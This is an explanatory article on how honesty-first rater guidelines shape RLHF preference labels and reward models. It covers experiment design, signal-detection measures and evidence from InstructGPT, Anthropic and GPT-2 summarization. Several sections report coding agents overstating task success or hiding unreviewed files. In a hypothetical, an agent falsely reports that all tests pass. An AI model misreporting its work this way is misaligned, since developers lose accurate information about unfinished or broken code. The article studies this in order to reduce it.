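# How Honesty-First Instructions Affect Human Preference Labels

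## Preference labels and what an honesty-first instruction asks of raters

A preference label records which of two or more answers a person judged better. Developers of language models collect thousands of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's choices rather than an answer key. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, and "rater" here covers them all.

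Raters usually work from a written guideline on what makes one answer better than another. Some developers add an honesty-first instruction, which tells raters to rank truthful, candid answers above answers that merely seem more helpful or read better. Developers add it because raters can mistake a confident tone for a correct answer, and a model trained on their choices will learn to sound confident.

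### From a choice to a trained model

A rater sees a prompt (the request someone gave the model), two answers to it and the guideline, and picks an answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical dataset entry contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. It leaves out the guideline and the rater's reasons. Because the later stages of training use only these entries, an honesty-first instruction can affect them only through the rater's choice.

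Projects collect preferences in different ways. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed crowdworkers two responses at each step of a live chat and let them mark how strongly they preferred one. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reducing graded judgments to a binary choice as common practice. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking K outputs yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, though the researchers dropped ties.

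The pairs then train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. For each pair Ouyang and colleagues minimized the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's number, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's number rises above the other's. The gap between the two numbers stands for the log odds that a rater would prefer the first answer: a gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73 raters in 100 would choose it.

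In the last stage, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

### Two reports from a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair the login code of a web application. The agent stops with two tests failing and the password-reset page unchecked. A rater sees two reports on this work side by side and must pick one. The clean report states that the login bug is fixed and all tests pass. The candid report states that the login bug is fixed, that two tests still fail, and that the agent did not check the password-reset page. The last two statements are failure admissions, which are statements that part of the task is not done or not checked.

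The pair is hypothetical, but similar situations are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also categorized 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, and 69.3% of those overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent added a database setup routine and assured the user that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only after the user objected that its routine had discarded every command.

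In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the same behavior in a controlled setting. They gave twelve models file-review tasks that fit within each model's reading limit and asked each agent to report the scope of its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or omitted the gap. Only about one in five incomplete runs therefore produced a candid report that raters could reward.

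Without a guideline, each rater decides what "better" means. Many projects come close to this. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes a tendency to underspecify the criteria and let the reward model learn them from the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters interpret even a familiar word such as "helpful" differently. One rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

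In the login example, a rater who thinks a helpful agent is one that finishes the job would probably choose the clean report, while a rater who imagines releasing the code the next morning would choose the candid one. The clean report also sounds more assertive, meaning more confident and authoritative regardless of accuracy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. How much this would favor the clean report in this pair is a guess.

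Under an honesty-first guideline, raters should choose the candid report, because the clean report's main claim is false. An example with invented numbers shows how many raters must do so before training favors the candid report. If 30 raters in 100 choose it without the instruction, a reward model that fits those choices exactly scores it 0.85 lower than the clean one (the natural logarithm of 0.3/0.7 is −0.85). If the instruction raises the 30 to 45, a sizable change in human behavior, the candid report still scores 0.20 lower, and training still favors the clean one. Training favors the candid report only when more than half of the raters choose it. A real reward model generalizes over many thousands of pairs and will not fit any one of them exactly, but the direction of the pressure is the same.

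### How developers word the instruction

Three projects wrote the instruction in quite different ways in their guidelines. These guidelines are indirect evidence of how raters behave, because they show what developers requested, and none of the projects set out to measure the effect of that request.

Anthropic's version urged raters to value honesty but didn't tell them what to do when the more honest response was not the more helpful one. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. The on-screen task, which asked for the "more helpful and honest" response, didn't address that conflict either.

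A longer page, which raters reached through a link, filled part of the gap with worked examples. It also included blunter warnings, such as "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!" In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The page rates a flat quote of 317 dollars as terrible, because the model could not know the price. It rates a bare statement that the model cannot search the internet as good. An answer that admits the lack of live data, points the user to a search engine and gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars is rated better still. The examples are thus more precise than the slogan, because they rank honest answers above invented ones and also favor honest answers that help the user. By this standard, the coding agent's candid report is the better one, and it would be better still if it named the failing tests and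 suggested a next step.

On the same page, raters were told to fact-check specific claims. In the paper, though, Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking, and that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing dead web links. They write that the instruction "presumably" explains some improvement in their models' honesty.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model, to follow instructions. Their guideline for the final evaluations stated that, for most tasks, "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." Raters were to make an exception and rank the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes domains such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

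The exception makes the login example less clear-cut. The guideline defines a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead, which counts heavily against the clean report. But a rater could regard two failing tests among several hundred as a slight inaccuracy, note that login code is not on the list of high-stakes domains, and prefer the clean report while still following the rule. Under the guideline, raters decide borderline cases by considering which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help with the task. Someone who has to depend on the code would probably want to know about the failures.

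More importantly, OpenAI's raters applied this order when they judged finished models, not when they labeled the training data. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so InstructGPT's reward model learned from helpfulness-first choices. The researchers were looking at ways to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training through refusals, but worried that a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocuous requests. They also thought that applications carry different levels of risk, so no single setting would suit them all. That is a serious argument against simply moving an honesty-first order into training. Because raters used the two orders for different tasks and on different material, comparing them would not isolate the effect of the wording.

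The strictest wording is a tie-break rule, in which style counts only when two answers are equal on substance. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, studied models that abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a misleading hint. They asked people to audit their automatic scoring under the rule that "Correctness is the primary consideration." Raters were to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if two responses were tied on correctness and on how they handled the hint. They could also mark a tie, or mark both responses as bad. Under this rule polish cannot make up for an error, whereas OpenAI's order lets a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a small loss of truth.

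The audit was an easy setting for such a rule. Every rater had at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could see the reference answer, whereas most raters who produce training labels have no answer key. The labels also served to check the scorer rather than to train a model.

Applying the rule to agent reports also requires specifying what has to be correct. The code behind the clean report and the candid report is the same. A rater who judges the code will call the two tied and choose the more fluent report, which may be the clean one, the outcome the rule is meant to prevent. A rater who judges the statements in the reports will choose the candid one. Yang and colleagues explicitly distinguish the success of the work from the accuracy of the report, since an agent can accurately report unfinished work or misdescribe work that succeeded. A tie-break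 rule for reports would need to make clear that the accuracy of the report comes first.

### What has to go right

An honesty-first instruction, whatever its form, works only if the rater reads it, remembers it while choosing, recognizes which answer is more honest, and lets that honesty outweigh the other answer's merits.

Reading the instructions is the easiest of these to arrange, but it is still hard to confirm. Bai and colleagues put basic instructions in a pop-up window when the interface first loaded, but raters had to follow the link to see the worked examples. Of the roughly 40 contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues, 19 answered a survey, and all 19 agreed that the instructions made the task clear. People who liked the job may have been more likely to reply, and raters who find instructions clear may not still be applying them on the two-hundredth pair.

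Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on decades of work in psychology, argue that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are most prominent at that moment. If they are right, an instruction competes with everything else on the screen, and how prominent it is when raters choose matters along with its content. Anthropic's basic instructions stayed available throughout the task, and both companies ran chat channels where raters could ask about hard cases.

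Noticing a false claim is probably the hardest step in the login example. Since the two reports contradict each other, an attentive rater can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one from the text alone. Tone is a poor guide, because a hedge (wording such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" that signals doubt) can appear in a false answer as easily as in a true one. The honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a scoring template apparently written for AI annotators rather than people, therefore has the judge check whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. To make that check, a rater needs to know what is correct, which here means seeing the test results. Even with an agent's full records, Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they examined. Reports that leave a gap unmentioned may be even harder to catch, because they need not contain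 any false sentence.

An interface can do some of this work. The platform described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) gives raters retrieved reference notes and has them score each response separately on points such as factual grounding before comparing the two, so they have to consider accuracy before choosing a favorite. For the coding agent, an equivalent interface would show the test log next to the reports and ask about each report's claims before the rater chooses.

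A rater who notices that one report is more honest than the other still has to act on that difference. The candid report contains bad news about unfinished work, while the clean one is what the developer hoped to read. An instruction that only urges honesty leaves the rater to resolve this conflict alone, but a priority order or tie-break rule resolves most of it in advance.

Losses at each step compound. If each of the four steps worked for 90% of raters, independently of the others, only about 66% would choose as the instruction asks (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.656). The rest would choose as they would have without it. A weak result from an honesty-first instruction could therefore come from a page nobody opened, from missing test logs, or from raters who saw the problem and preferred the good news anyway, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

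## How to tell whether an instruction changed the choices

The most direct way to find out is an experiment. A developer takes a fixed set of answer pairs, assigns raters at random to one of two guidelines, and counts how often each group picks the candid answer. One group gets a generic guideline that asks for the better answer. The other gets the same guideline with the honesty-first instruction added. The instruction effect is the difference between the two shares:

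$$\text{instruction effect} = P(\text{candid answer chosen} \mid \text{honesty-first}) - P(\text{candid answer chosen} \mid \text{generic})$$

The invented rise in the login example, from 30 raters in 100 to 45, is an effect of 15 points.

Random assignment matters because raters differ. If the developer gave the new guideline to its most experienced raters, their experience, not the guideline, could account for the 15 points. Using the same pairs in both groups matters because some candid answers are easier to like than others.

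The evidence on these methods is indirect because none of the researchers cited for them randomly assigned an honesty-first instruction to raters. The closest case involves models, in a public dataset of about 256,000 model answers called UltraFeedback. Its builders drew a principle such as honesty or helpfulness at random and added it to the model's instructions before each answer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) uses that random draw to measure how an honesty instruction changes a model's writing. Randomly assigning the instruction to raters would similarly measure how it changes their choices.

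Asking raters whether they followed the instruction is a poor substitute for this experiment. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much they cared about seven qualities and then rated 29,347 model responses. People who said they cared more about a quality tended to favor responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measures of it. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not cover, were at least as strongly associated with ratings. A rater could therefore sincerely report putting honesty first while mostly favoring longer answers.

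### What the instruction changes inside a choice

A simple model of choice helps to explain what an instruction might do. It treats each answer as a bundle of features and each rater as someone who weighs the differences between the two bundles. For answers A and B,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = b + w_c\,\Delta_{\text{candor}} + w_a\,\Delta_{\text{assertiveness}} + w_q\,\Delta_{\text{quality}}$$

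Each $\Delta$ is A's value on a feature minus B's, and each $w$ is the weight raters put on that feature. The left side is the log odds of choosing A, which is also what the gap between two reward-model scores represents. The constant $b$ measures any tendency to favor the answer shown first, as in the model of people's choices between AI teammates in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). An honesty-first instruction changes the weights, so the analyst fits a separate set for each guideline and compares them.

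Researchers have used this kind of model on several sorts of choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) applied it to choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) first put every feature on a common scale, which makes the weights easier to compare.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model of this kind to real preference labels. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including truthfulness and assertiveness, and the model used these comparisons to predict which response the crowdworker had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, close to the roughly 72% of a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Any single feature changed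 the probability of a choice by at most about 6%, and the ranking of the features depended on the experimental setup. The weights describe what the raters rewarded, but they can't show how much of it came from the guideline, because there was no comparison group with a different one.

Candor and assertiveness are also hard to separate in practice. Answers that admit a gap usually sound less assertive, so in most natural pairs the more candid answer is also the less assertive one. If raters start choosing the candid report, the data may fit a higher weight on candor and a lower weight on assertiveness equally well. Telling these explanations apart requires pairs in which the more candid answer isn't also the less assertive one.

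### Warranted admissions and needless hedges

One way to make such pairs is to add a needless hedge to one report. Suppose the coding agent fixed the login bug, all the tests passed, and it checked the password-reset page. In one report, the agent states this plainly. In the other, it says the bug is probably fixed but that it can't be certain. The second report gives the user no true information that the first lacks, and it may lead them to recheck finished work. Raters with good sensitivity would choose the plain report here, and would choose a report that admits a gap when the gap exists.

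If an experiment includes only warranted admissions, a blanket shift toward hedged answers looks like a success. In an invented example, half the pairs contain a warranted admission and half contain a needless hedge, and the two answers in each pair are otherwise equally good. Under the generic guideline, raters choose the answer with the warranted admission 45% of the time and the one with the needless hedge 35% of the time. With the honesty-first instruction, these figures rise to 65% and 45%. The table adds a third row, also invented, in which the instruction produces only a blanket shift.

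| Invented result | Warranted admission chosen | Needless hedge chosen | Average | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic guideline | 45% | 35% | 40% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Instruction improves sensitivity | 65% | 45% | 55% | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| Instruction causes a blanket shift only | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.25 | −0.13 |

Both versions of the instruction raise the average from 40% to 55%. An analyst who counted every hedged answer as candid would report the same 15-point improvement for each.

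The last two columns come from signal-detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of warranted admissions that raters choose, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of needless hedges they choose. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 65% becomes about 0.39. A larger $d'$ means raters better separate warranted admissions from needless hedges. A positive $c$ means they are reluctant to choose hedged answers, and a negative $c$ means they lean toward them.

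In the second row, $d'$ almost doubles and $c$ falls, so the instruction improved raters' judgment and also made them more likely to favor hedged answers in general. In the third row, only $c$ changes.

The weights lead to the same conclusion. If a warranted admission has one unit more candor and one unit less assertiveness than its rival, and a needless hedge differs only in having one unit less assertiveness, the generic percentages imply a weight of 0.42 on candor and 0.62 on assertiveness. In the second row, the candor weight rises to 0.82 and the assertiveness weight falls to 0.20. In the third row, the candor weight stays at about 0.41 and the assertiveness weight drops to zero, which would mean that raters had stopped minding hedges but cared no more about candor than before.

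Training can make people better at telling two things apart, or just more inclined to give one answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested for both effects in analysts who learned to recognize AI-generated images from 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that might simply have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell generated images from real ones, rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their criterion, or tendency to favor one answer, moved only 0.12 toward calling images generated, a shift too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.230). A guideline in which the hedged answer wins every worked example could likewise teach annotators to favor hedged answers, and its developer could check for this by measuring sensitivity and criterion separately.

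Misinformation researchers have long faced this problem, because a warning about false news can also make people doubt true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, therefore reports two numbers. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardized difference of 1.12), and they were slightly better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones (0.32).

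The mix of items can also distort the result. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, some of the general skepticism seen after such training may be an artifact of study design, such as including more false items than true ones. Raters who see ten warranted hedges for every needless one might likewise learn that the hedged answer is usually right. An even split avoids teaching them this, but real work may contain quite a different mix.

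### How many judgments the experiment needs

The number depends on the size of the effect and on how confident the developer wants to be. A common choice is a 5% test with 80% power. The test reports an effect in 5% of experiments where none exists, and it detects a real effect of the assumed size in 80% of them. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of judgments in each group is approximately

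$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% settings. For the invented rise from 40% to 55%, this gives about 170 independent judgments per group, or 340 in all. That is cheap by the standards of a labeling project.

Showing that the instruction improved sensitivity takes many more judgments. In the invented example, choices of warranted admissions rise by 20 points and choices of needless hedges by 10, so the experiment has to detect the 10-point difference. Four percentages now contribute random error instead of two, so the top of the fraction becomes the sum of all four $p(1-p)$ terms, which is 0.95, and the bottom becomes 0.10 squared. The result is about 745 judgments in each of the four cells, or nearly 3,000 in all. Testing the difference in log odds, which is the change in the weight on candor, takes about 820 per cell.

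An experiment with 340 judgments, split evenly across the four cells, would detect that 10-point difference only about 16% of the time. Its designers could easily find a clear overall rise but no significant difference between the two kinds of pairs, and wrongly conclude that the instruction had produced a blanket shift.

These totals assume independent judgments, but judgments from the same rater are correlated because some raters like candor more than others whatever the guideline. A standard correction multiplies the number of judgments needed by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs each rater judges and $\rho$ measures how alike one rater's judgments are. With invented values of 20 pairs per rater and $\rho = 0.05$, the 170 judgments would become about 330, or roughly 17 raters per group. The pairs also need to be varied, since a result from a dozen login reports is weak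 evidence about medical questions.

### How often raters disagree with themselves

Raters shown the same pair twice do not always make the same choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to facts about them and the other without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated their preferred answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had rated it only "slightly" better.

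Ten raters is a small group. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%. Honesty pairs might also produce more or less agreement than these did.

When the same raters label a set of pairs before and after seeing the honesty-first instruction, some labels may change for other reasons. If the raters behaved like those in the memory study, about a third of the labels would change even without the instruction. A meaningful measure is the net movement toward candid answers, compared with a group that labels the pairs twice under the generic guideline.

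Noise also shrinks the effect an experiment measures. Suppose each judgment had a 40% chance of being a coin flip. Two rounds would then agree 68% of the time, which matches the memory study. If an instruction raised the candid answer's share of settled, non-random choices by 25 points, its share of all choices would rise by only 15 points, and detecting the smaller effect would take almost three times as many judgments. Coin flips are only one possible explanation for the 68%, though, and some of the changes between rounds may have been real changes of mind.

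Keswani and colleagues found more stability in their kidney study, in which over 400 people repeated six comparisons within and across sessions. On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often in difficult cases where several considerations conflicted. In the choice model, these cases are pairs with log odds close to zero.

Close pairs are noisy, but they are also the pairs where an instruction can shift choices most. Adding 0.5 to the log odds raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 62%, but from 90% only to 94%. The researchers in the memory study dropped "slightly better" judgments before fitting their model because those judgments were less consistent, which made sense for their purpose. Doing the same in an honesty experiment would discard many of the pairs in which the guideline could have changed the choice.

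### Finding inconsistent raters, and the trouble with removing them

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets of 100-point ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated and flagged those whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. They flagged 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

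Some cases are hard to explain as changes of opinion. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and classified 25 of them as answers with no real opinion behind them. All 44 had been selected for large differences, so that proportion does not describe ratings in general.

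PluriHarms measures each rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with the variation expected from a random selection of their ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the rater treats related prompts alike. The measure is imperfect because a careful rater who separates mild privacy problems from severe ones will also show wide variation.

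Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than those in the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but the analysis reports them as the gap between the two halves. Because the halves are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by about half that gap. In a separate simulation with five raters per prompt, using only consistent raters changed 17 majority verdicts, and using only inconsistent ones changed 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from drawing on a smaller pool of raters.

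The important finding for an honesty experiment is that inconsistent raters differed from the others in a particular direction. If the instruction affects consistency, filtering out inconsistent raters afterward will remove different kinds of people from each group. Suppose a vague honesty slogan confuses raters who would otherwise have chosen the clean report, and a filter then removes them. The remaining raters will look more committed to candor than the full group was. It is safer to measure consistency before raters see either guideline, or to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the filtered result separately.

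Ghafouri and colleagues recommend hiding repeats among ordinary items. They suggest that repeats make up 5–8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and 15–20 repeats per rater. At those rates, a rater must judge roughly 190 to 400 items before anyone can reliably assess their consistency. A short experiment can't collect that many judgments from each rater, but it can pool each group's repeats to estimate how noisy the group is. Both groups should also work over the same period, since consistency can decline over weeks.

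Repeats don't reveal when a rater consistently misunderstands the guideline, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who thinks "honest" means "blunt" may choose the blunt answer every time and look perfectly reliable. Interviews about how raters understood the guideline are one way to catch this.

### Why existing datasets can't settle the question

It would be much cheaper to compare how often candid answers won in two existing datasets, one from a developer that told its raters to value honesty and one from a developer that didn't. But the two projects will usually also have used different prompts, models, raters, pay and screens, and any of these could produce the difference.

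The format in which raters judge responses may affect their labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 graduate students 720 items from Anthropic's data, each with two responses, and had two of them judge each item. The students judged the same items in two formats at different times, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. Their scores and direct choices gave the same result, including "no preference," only 60% of the time. Most items that divided raters in one format did not divide them in the other.

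Some of that 40% is probably ordinary inconsistency. The students did not repeat either format, so the study can't show how much, but the raters in the memory study changed their minds about a third of the time even when the format stayed the same. An outsider comparing two published datasets also has to separate inconsistency from the effect of the instruction, and the datasets usually have different raters and different items.

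Differences between the answers can also be mistaken for an effect of the instruction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that the two responses in a typical preference pair differ in many ways at once. The pair therefore can't isolate the effect of any one phrase. Candid answers in one dataset might be longer or better organized than those in another. If so, raters told to value honesty could have chosen more of them for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

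An old dataset can still supply response pairs. A developer can draw a random sample, sort the pairs by whether the hedge was warranted, and send them to two new groups of raters who differ only in the guideline they read.

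## Preference datasets whose raters were told to value honesty

Several developers have given raters honesty instructions in real projects and published some of the results. None of these projects had a control group, so the results can't show how much the instructions changed raters' choices. They do show what raters chose under such instructions and how models trained on those choices behaved. Reward models provide less direct evidence because they only approximate their raters' choices.

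### Truthfulness rose under two different guidelines

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and they tentatively credit that instruction with some of their models' gains in honesty. They measured honesty with a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised the scores of the larger models, and the gain grew with model size. The researchers still saw "significant room for improvement" and did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty.

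This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the guideline's line about lying from that of everything else the model learned in training. Raters made about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons for the main dataset. A model that learns to give better-informed answers from those comparisons may repeat fewer misconceptions regardless of what the guideline tells raters about honesty.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness still rose. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The TruthfulQA results are less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in the introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they describe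 the gains as small, though significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

A developer can therefore get a more truthful model without ranking truthfulness first, and Anthropic might have seen its gain without the warning about lying. But OpenAI's raters were still supposed to treat truthfulness as part of what users implicitly wanted, so their training labels weren't collected without an honesty instruction. InstructGPT was also trained on example answers that contractors had written.

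OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They still chose the largest InstructGPT model's output over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The model could do well under both orders because they conflict only when the more helpful answer is also less truthful or more harmful. We can't tell from the overall win rate how often that happened. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the resulting model.

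Anthropic's labels were also noisy. Its researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Bai and colleagues had picked their regular crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement with the researchers. They suspect that the 320 examples were a poor sample, since their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. The disagreements could be about any aspect of an answer, so the 63% doesn't measure how well crowdworkers followed the line about lying in their instructions. Their frequent choice of answers with dead links is better evidence, because they could have found the error with one click.

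### A rule against inaccuracy and a shortcut

Raters can also follow instructions in unintended ways. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers working through the data company Scale AI read each text and chose the best of four summaries. Their guideline said that a good summary accurately states the important points and a bad one includes information missing from the text, but it did not mention copying.

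After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy and measured the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source.

| Version of GPT-2 | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on summaries | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 91.7% | 96.3% |
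| Trained on human-written summaries | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 83.6% | 96.9% |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then labels | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 69.6% | 94.0% |
| Trained on labels only | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 2.5% | 29.0% |

The model that copied most was also by far the most accurate, since a sentence copied from an article is usually accurate. The accuracy rule alone explains some of the copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally before training, and the copied summaries were accurate, so labels that rewarded accuracy also rewarded copying.

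That doesn't explain why labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones that people had written. They preferred the summaries from the model trained only on labels to the human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary even more often, for 89% and 97%. The researchers disagreed with these choices, and considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

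OpenAI's 2019 blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the heuristic "if the summary copies, then select it." The team inferred this from the labelers' choices. It is plausible because spotting a copied sentence takes far less effort than checking a paraphrase. Quality control failed to catch the habit. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes while the model was still training, and the team often noticed drops in quality only after a training run had ended.

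Some of the labelers' choices may still have been sensible. In one of the paper's randomly selected Reddit examples, the human-written summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic," and many careful raters would not have chosen it either. This explanation is less convincing for the news articles.

The accuracy rule may have worked as intended, but labelers apparently judged accuracy by a visible sign of it, which let them skip the harder question of whether the summary was good. Hedges are a similarly visible sign of honesty. A rater judging hundreds of pairs under an honesty-first guideline could start choosing whichever answer admits doubt, and a model trained on those labels would learn to admit doubt everywhere.

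### Needless hedges in InstructGPT

InstructGPT may have learned to overhedge from its labelers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved, including the cannonball's size, weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the model overhedges partly because they told labelers to reward "epistemic humility," or modesty about what one knows. In their account, labelers chose hedged outputs, the reward model learned that preference, and the language model learned it from the reward model.

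This is the clearest report from production of an honesty-related instruction changing a model's behavior, and it describes a blanket shift. However, the researchers only suspected that the instruction was the cause. They chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, did not count how often it occurred, and had no comparison labels from raters who had not read about humility.

Hedging did not always make InstructGPT more honest. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model answered that there was no clear answer, listed theories that it attributed to "some experts," and noted a lack of hard scientific evidence. These hedges treated a ridiculous premise as an open question. OpenAI covered this kind of case in its guideline for the final evaluations. It told raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather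 than answer that "it's not totally clear."

### How hedged answers fared in the labels

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined how raters treat hedges in four existing preference datasets: Anthropic's, two of OpenAI's (one of summaries and one of answers written with web access), and a collection of synthetic instruction-following pairs. They marked which texts contained hedges and which contained expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain," and compared the chosen texts with the rejected ones.

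Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. If the datasets contained equal numbers of rejected and chosen texts, about 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, compared with the 50% expected if raters were indifferent to hedging. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so under the same assumption about 48% of those texts were chosen.

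In direct comparisons, Zhou and colleagues found that raters preferred plain texts to ones expressing certainty and liked hedged texts least. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than ones expressing certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones expressing certainty. These differences are modest. If 9% means a gap of nine percentage points between win rates, a plain text beats a hedged one about 54.5% to 45.5%. If it is a relative difference, the split is closer to 52% to 48%.

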